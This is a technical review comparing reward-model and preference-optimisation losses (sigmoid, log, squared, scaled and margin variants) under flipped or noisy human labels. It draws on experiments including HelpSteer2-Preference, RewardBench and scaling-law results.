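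The gap is indeed smaller. At 40% flips, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. It already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, so 1.2 and 2.2 points could be due to the added noise. Between 0% and 40% flips on HH-RLHF, performance dropped by 5.8 points with the ramp loss and 4.9 with DPO.

The ten seeds behind each score vary only the generation of answers, not the training. The paper's significance tests therefore account for variation between samples of answers, but not between training runs or between random choices of which labels to flip.

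DPO itself lost only about 5 points on either dataset at a flip rate of 40%, which is surprisingly little given that 20,000 labels flipped at that rate carry about as much information as 800 clean ones. Much of the win rate probably comes from the fine-tuning on preferred responses that precedes preference training. A score for the fine-tuned model alone would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

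The conflicting results for robust DPO are harder to explain. On IMDb it recovered all the performance lost to the flips, but here its score stays within half a point of DPO's at every flip rate. Jiang and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF fall in between, with debiasing raising the ranking accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 0.8 to 3.3 points. One possible reason is that larger margins almost automatically improve a film review's sentiment score but are not enough to make an answer helpful.

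Under random flips, both the sigmoid loss and the debiased log loss still favor the right answer on average, so that property can't explain the difference between them in these results. They differ in how strongly they respond to a flipped label when the model is confident. At a flip rate of 40% and a margin of $-6$, the gradient has a size of 3.0 for the debiased log loss and 0.002 for the sigmoid loss. Nishimori and colleagues did not test squared loss or the noise-aware log loss, but both come close to the sigmoid loss at high flip rates. At 40%, the slope of the rescaled squared loss with respect to the predicted probability varies only between 4 and 6, while the slope of the sigmoid loss is constant. If a weak response to labels that contradict the model is what helps, squared loss and the noise-aware log loss should also beat the debiased log loss. Weng and colleagues found no such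 difference, but their test was too small to detect one of 2 or 3 points.

### How annotators differ from a random number generator

These experiments exactly simulate the noise from local privacy, because randomised response also flips labels at random. They simulate human error less well because, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge, people make more errors on pairs of similar responses, whereas random flips are equally likely on every pair.

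Several of the datasets contain no pairs of similar responses. Chowdhury and colleagues removed film reviews with close scores, Weng and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and GPT-4o wrote the financial responses to contrast. Flipping 40% of the labels on the safety pairs marks the unsafe answer as better in 40% of them, a mistake few real annotators would make. At the same average error rate, uniform flips therefore mislabel more clear preferences than human error would, and fewer close ones.

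Some losses push margins towards infinity, a weakness that also goes undetected on clear pairs. When one response is always better, no margin is too large, but these losses can overshoot when there is genuine disagreement. The sigmoid loss, for example, treats a 60% preference like a 99% one, which cannot be detected by measuring only which response wins. The digit pairs do contain genuine disagreement, but Nishimori and colleagues scored only the ranking.

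The more serious omission is errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and annotators who like long answers mislabel 60% of the remaining pairs. The overall error rate is only 12%. Uniform flips at that rate would leave the majority preference intact on every pair, but these errors reverse it on a fifth of the data, and a model can easily learn the rule behind them. More data of the same kind reinforces the wrong rule. None of the corrections tested here would fix this, since each assumes the true preference is still the more common label.

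The experimenters also knew the rate of the flips they added, but HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback already contained wrong labels. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, adding flips at 20% brings the total to 26%, and a method set to correct for 20% corrects too little. The 0% column also includes the original errors, so the measured drop in performance from 0% to 20% understates the drop from perfect labels to 20%.

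The flip rates are also high. The language model tests add flips at 20% or more, and the privacy tests go up to 44%, while 80% agreement between annotators would imply a rate of 11% even if every disagreement were an error. The models are small compared with those developers deploy. The largest one trained on deliberately flipped labels in these tests has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter model in the robust DPO paper was trained only on the original labels. Larger models can memorise more from a single pass, which should favour losses that ignore labels the model confidently contradicts. They also start out better at judging which response is preferable, so they may need less from the labels.

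## Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

All the losses so far need two responses to the same prompt. Rating regression needs only one. A person gives a response a number $y$, and the reward model learns to predict it by minimising

$$\big(r(x,a)-y\big)^2.$$

With unlimited data, the fitted score for a response is the average rating people would give it. If the reward is linear, the fit has an exact solution, as with squared loss on the margin.

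*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with Bradley-Terry training on the same responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then recorded which of two responses they preferred and how strongly.

### Levels and order

On the helpfulness scale, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. A regression model's scores mostly stay within that range, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed reference point. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained gave a set of test responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

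Comparisons show differences that a coarse rating scale misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the difference in ratings correlated strongly with the strength of the preference (0.90).

Ratings, unlike comparisons, can put two responses in the wrong order when annotators differ in strictness. Suppose the responses deserve a 2 and a 3, and a lenient annotator adds 1 to every rating while a strict one subtracts 1. If the lenient annotator rates the first response and the strict one rates the second, the responses receive a 3 and a 2, which reverses their order. If either annotator rates both, the difference between the ratings is correct. Comparisons always have this protection because one annotator judges both responses. They are also safe from slow drift, such as an annotator growing stricter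 over an afternoon.

An error that shifts all the ratings for one prompt equally does little harm in RLHF, because it cancels in the margin between two answers to that prompt, but it matters to a developer who filters answers by a fixed threshold.

If a share $\alpha$ of ratings are careless, picked at random from 0 to 4, a response's average rating moves from $\mu$ to $(1-\alpha)\mu+2\alpha$. Differences between responses all shrink by the same factor, $1-\alpha$, so the fitted ranking stays the same. Randomly flipping comparisons, however, can change the ranking.

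The same arithmetic corrects ratings that people randomise for privacy. With five possible ratings and $\varepsilon=1$, randomised response reports the true rating 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. On average, this shrinks each rating's distance from the midpoint, 2, by a factor of 3.9. The learner can multiply the distance by 3.9 and then use squared loss, although a reported 4 becomes 9.8. For a choice between two options with the same $\varepsilon$, the factor is only 2.2.

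### One extreme rating

Squared loss gives large errors a large influence. Suppose five people would rate response A at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.6, and all rate response B at 3. If one of them enters 0 for A instead of 4, A's average falls to 2.8, below B's.

At a score of 3.6, the gradient from the mistaken 0 is nine times as large as the one from a 4. Minimising the absolute error would fit the median, which is 3 after the mistake, so A and B would tie. If the five people had compared the responses and all preferred A, one reversed label would have left A ahead four to one.

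The damage is limited here because a rating cannot be wrong by more than 4 points. A wider scale, such as PRISM's 0 to 100, allows larger errors.

### The same responses, rated and compared

Three to five annotators judged each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference and could not declare a tie. As they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement, which made up 10% of HelpSteer2-Preference. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw judgements and 0.878 after filtering.

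Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and was tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. The table gives the overall scores. The losses that use preference strength are explained below.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating regression, five qualities | 92.4 |
| Rating regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Log loss | 91.5 |
| Log loss with a margin term | 91.5 |
| Log loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
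| Helpfulness regression, then log loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then log loss with a margin term | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled log loss | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that the data format and training approach matter little if the model uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength. A score of 93% on this many pairs has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench and reported the best, so part of each score may be luck.

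Training with regression first and then Bradley-Terry raised the score to 93.7. Extrapolating the change in weights between the two stages brought it to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard in October 2024. The reverse order reached only 92.2. The Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, so its squared errors were very large when regression began on targets between 0 and 4.

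A control experiment suggests that the gain came from the extra labels. When the second stage used comparisons derived from the ratings, instead of the annotators' own preferences, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone.

The effect of the labels is clearer for DPO. Policies trained on the annotators' preferences had a win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to a set of instructions. Policies trained on comparisons derived from ratings had a win rate of 32.6%. Standard errors were below 2 points. Adding a margin term or scaling the loss by preference strength changed the result by less than one point.

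These results do not isolate the effect of using squared loss rather than log loss, because the regression models were trained on ratings for two passes and the Bradley-Terry models on filtered preferences for one.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with 40 language models of about 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, and they report in an appendix that regression did better by a large margin. Their setup has the same differences in labels and number of passes. The regression models also used comparisons, because the researchers searched about four million sets of weights for combining five predicted ratings into one score and chose the set that best matched held-out preferences. Their main finding is that replacing Llama 3 as the starting model with the best one of similar size improved RewardBench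 results by 3% to 14%.

### Using the strength of a preference

If annotators record how much better the winner is, the logistic loss can use that information in two ways. Let $s$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin term, which Wang and colleagues credit to the Llama 2 team, goes inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma(m-s).$$

Their own scaled loss puts the strength outside:

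$$-s\log\sigma(m).$$

The next table compares the two losses with the ordinary one, using values calculated from the formulas. The middle columns give the gradient size for a wrong label when the model correctly favours the other response by 3 points. The last column gives the best margin for a pair on which 80% of people agree and every label has a strength of 3.

| Loss | Wrong label, $s=1$ | Wrong label, $s=3$ | Best margin |
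|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Margin term | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.10 |
| Scaled | 0.95 | 2.86 | 1.39 |

The margin term hardly changes the effect of a wrong label, but it makes the loss improper. A margin of 4.10 implies 98% agreement instead of 80%. The scaled loss keeps the right margin when all the labels on a pair have the same strength, but a wrong "much better" label counts three times as much as a wrong "slightly better" one.

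When people comparing the same two options have preferences of different strengths, scaling the loss by strength can favour the minority's choice. For example, if 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% think B is much better, the scaled loss gives B a probability of 67%. Average ratings would probably favour B too, because they also reflect how strongly people feel.

Wang and colleagues argue that scaling should make training more robust because annotators make most of their mistakes on slight preferences. Suppose 60% of labels record slight preferences, 30% medium and 10% strong, with error rates of 20%, 10% and 2%. Then 15.2% of the labels are wrong, but the wrong labels carry only 12.4% of the weight under the scaled loss. If errors were equally common at every strength, as with randomised response, scaling would not reduce their share, and the uneven weights would make the fit as noisy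 as training on 17% fewer labels.

Larger weights make this trade-off more pronounced. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a loss, modelled on that of the open reward model INF-ORM, with weights of 1, 3 and 10. With these weights, wrong labels in the same example would carry 9.2% of the weight, but the uneven weighting would reduce precision as much as losing 53% of the labels.

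Private learning also takes more labels when people report how strong their preferences are. Someone who randomises only the direction of a preference still reveals its strength. To protect both, the device must randomise over all six possible answers, which raises the privacy factor at $\varepsilon=1$ from 2.2 to 4.5. Training then takes about 20 times as many labels as it would without privacy, instead of 4.7 times.

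Other methods reweight records according to the model's confidence. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies the log loss by the square root of the strength and by $(1-\sigma(m))^\gamma$, which emphasises pairs that the model gets wrong. With $\gamma=2$, a label that contradicts the model's prediction at $m=-6$ has a gradient 3.4 times as large as a label at $m=0$, against twice as large under ordinary log loss. This helps with hard but correct labels and makes wrong labels more harmful, whereas the Brier score does the reverse.

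Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, go the other way, with a margin term that needs no strength labels. Their reward model can still generate text, so they measure how surprising it finds each response and use

$$-\log\sigma(m-M),\qquad M=\text{surprise at the loser}-\text{surprise at the winner}.$$

If the model scores the recorded loser as more natural, $M$ is negative and the record has less influence. This may protect against wrong labels, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels when the model scores the pair wrongly. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over ordinary Bradley-Terry training in ranking role-play dialogue. Their full method also adds new training data, so the figure does not measure the effect of the margin alone.

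HelpSteer2-Preference has the only direct test of these losses on identical human labels. Scaling gained 1.2 points, and the margin term gained nothing. Filtering mattered about as much as scaling. Keeping the pairs whose judgements varied widely lowered the best two-stage model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the annotators' judgements lowered it to 92.3.

### Replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier

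Choosing the best of several responses requires only their order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore propose ignoring which responses were compared with each other. They train an ordinary classifier to distinguish winning responses, labelled 1, from losing ones, labelled 0, and use the log-odds of its prediction as the reward.

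The method works because a better response wins more often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the classifier learns

$$P(a\text{ wins}\mid x)=\mathbb E_{a'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big)\big],$$

where $a'$ is a random opponent. This probability rises with $r(x,a)$, so the order is right if all responses to a prompt face the same pool of opponents. Otherwise it can be wrong. Suppose A has a true score of 3 and always meets a response at 2.5, while C has a score of 1 and always meets a response at −1. A wins 62% of the time and C wins 88%, so the classifier puts C first.

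Sun and colleagues tested this with more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They simulated the annotators with an existing reward model, which labelled a pair with reward gap $\Delta$ correctly with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$. Changing $k$ varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They judged each trained model by the reward of the response it chose from 500.

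The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when more were. At $k=1$, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Noise of this form fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with all the true rewards multiplied by $k$, so a false assumption cannot explain this result. The Bradley-Terry models must have done worse because of limited data or imperfect training. The experiment shows that the structure of a reward model can affect its tolerance of noise. It does not show that one loss is more robust than another, because it did not test squared loss.

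Sun and colleagues also reduced the noise in the comparisons themselves by pairing responses to different prompts. These responses tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes. Reward models trained on these pairs did better, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. For a person, though, comparing how well two responses answer different prompts is much like rating both.

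### How performance grows with noisy comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and a share $q$ of them are relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$, its gain in reward is at most

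$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

The data term depends on how many of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt. There are at most about $2qM$ of these, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, and nothing is known about responses that nobody compared. The limit applies to every loss, because the proof lets the policy use the comparisons in any way. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some methods achieve growth of this form with noisy labels, although the constant depends on the noise.

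In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards. Smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The noisy labels were sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions.

The best reward still grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this curve explained 95% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% without noise. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it explained 96% and 99%. This growth is slow, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

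A good fit shows that the curve has the predicted shape, but the noise could still have done harm by making the curve lower or flatter. These labels contain only honest disagreement, so the 33.6% is not a flip rate. Aouad and colleagues trained only with the logistic loss, for which this noise is the ideal case, so the results do not show how any loss performs on reversed or corrupted labels.

### What open reward models use now

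The logistic loss remains the default. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the canonical implementation. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which scores answers about images as well as text, uses the plain logistic loss and leaves out pairs with equal or nearly equal preferences, since the loss uses only which response is better. AdaJudge and ChARM use modified versions of the logistic loss. These examples are not a systematic survey, but they contrast with 2024, when regression models such as ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward led RewardBench at various times.

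HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 successor to HelpSteer2-Preference, also moved towards comparisons. Wang and colleagues collected preferences and their strengths, and trained with the scaled log loss because it had beaten the plain and margin versions the year before. They started directly from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without a regression stage. They stopped using RewardBench, on which the top models had passed 95%. In some of its pairs, the formatting gave away the answer. For example, only the correct solutions had a box around the final result.

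Their results on RM-Bench, a harder test, varied with the training data even when the loss stayed the same. The same starting model scored 73.6% after training on Skywork's preference data, 77.3% on HelpSteer2-Preference and 82.4% on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference.

The highest scores came from generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. Training them with reinforcement learning on the same preferences raised the best RM-Bench score to 84.2%, or 85.5% when averaged over 32 critiques. Each judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as one from an ordinary reward model, so this approach is impractical for most RLHF.

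None of these studies trains one reward model with squared loss and another with log loss on the same human labels. HelpSteer3-Preference would allow such a test. A developer could fit the margin to the recorded preference strength with squared loss, fit the same pairs with the scaled log loss, and use the same starting model and number of passes for both.
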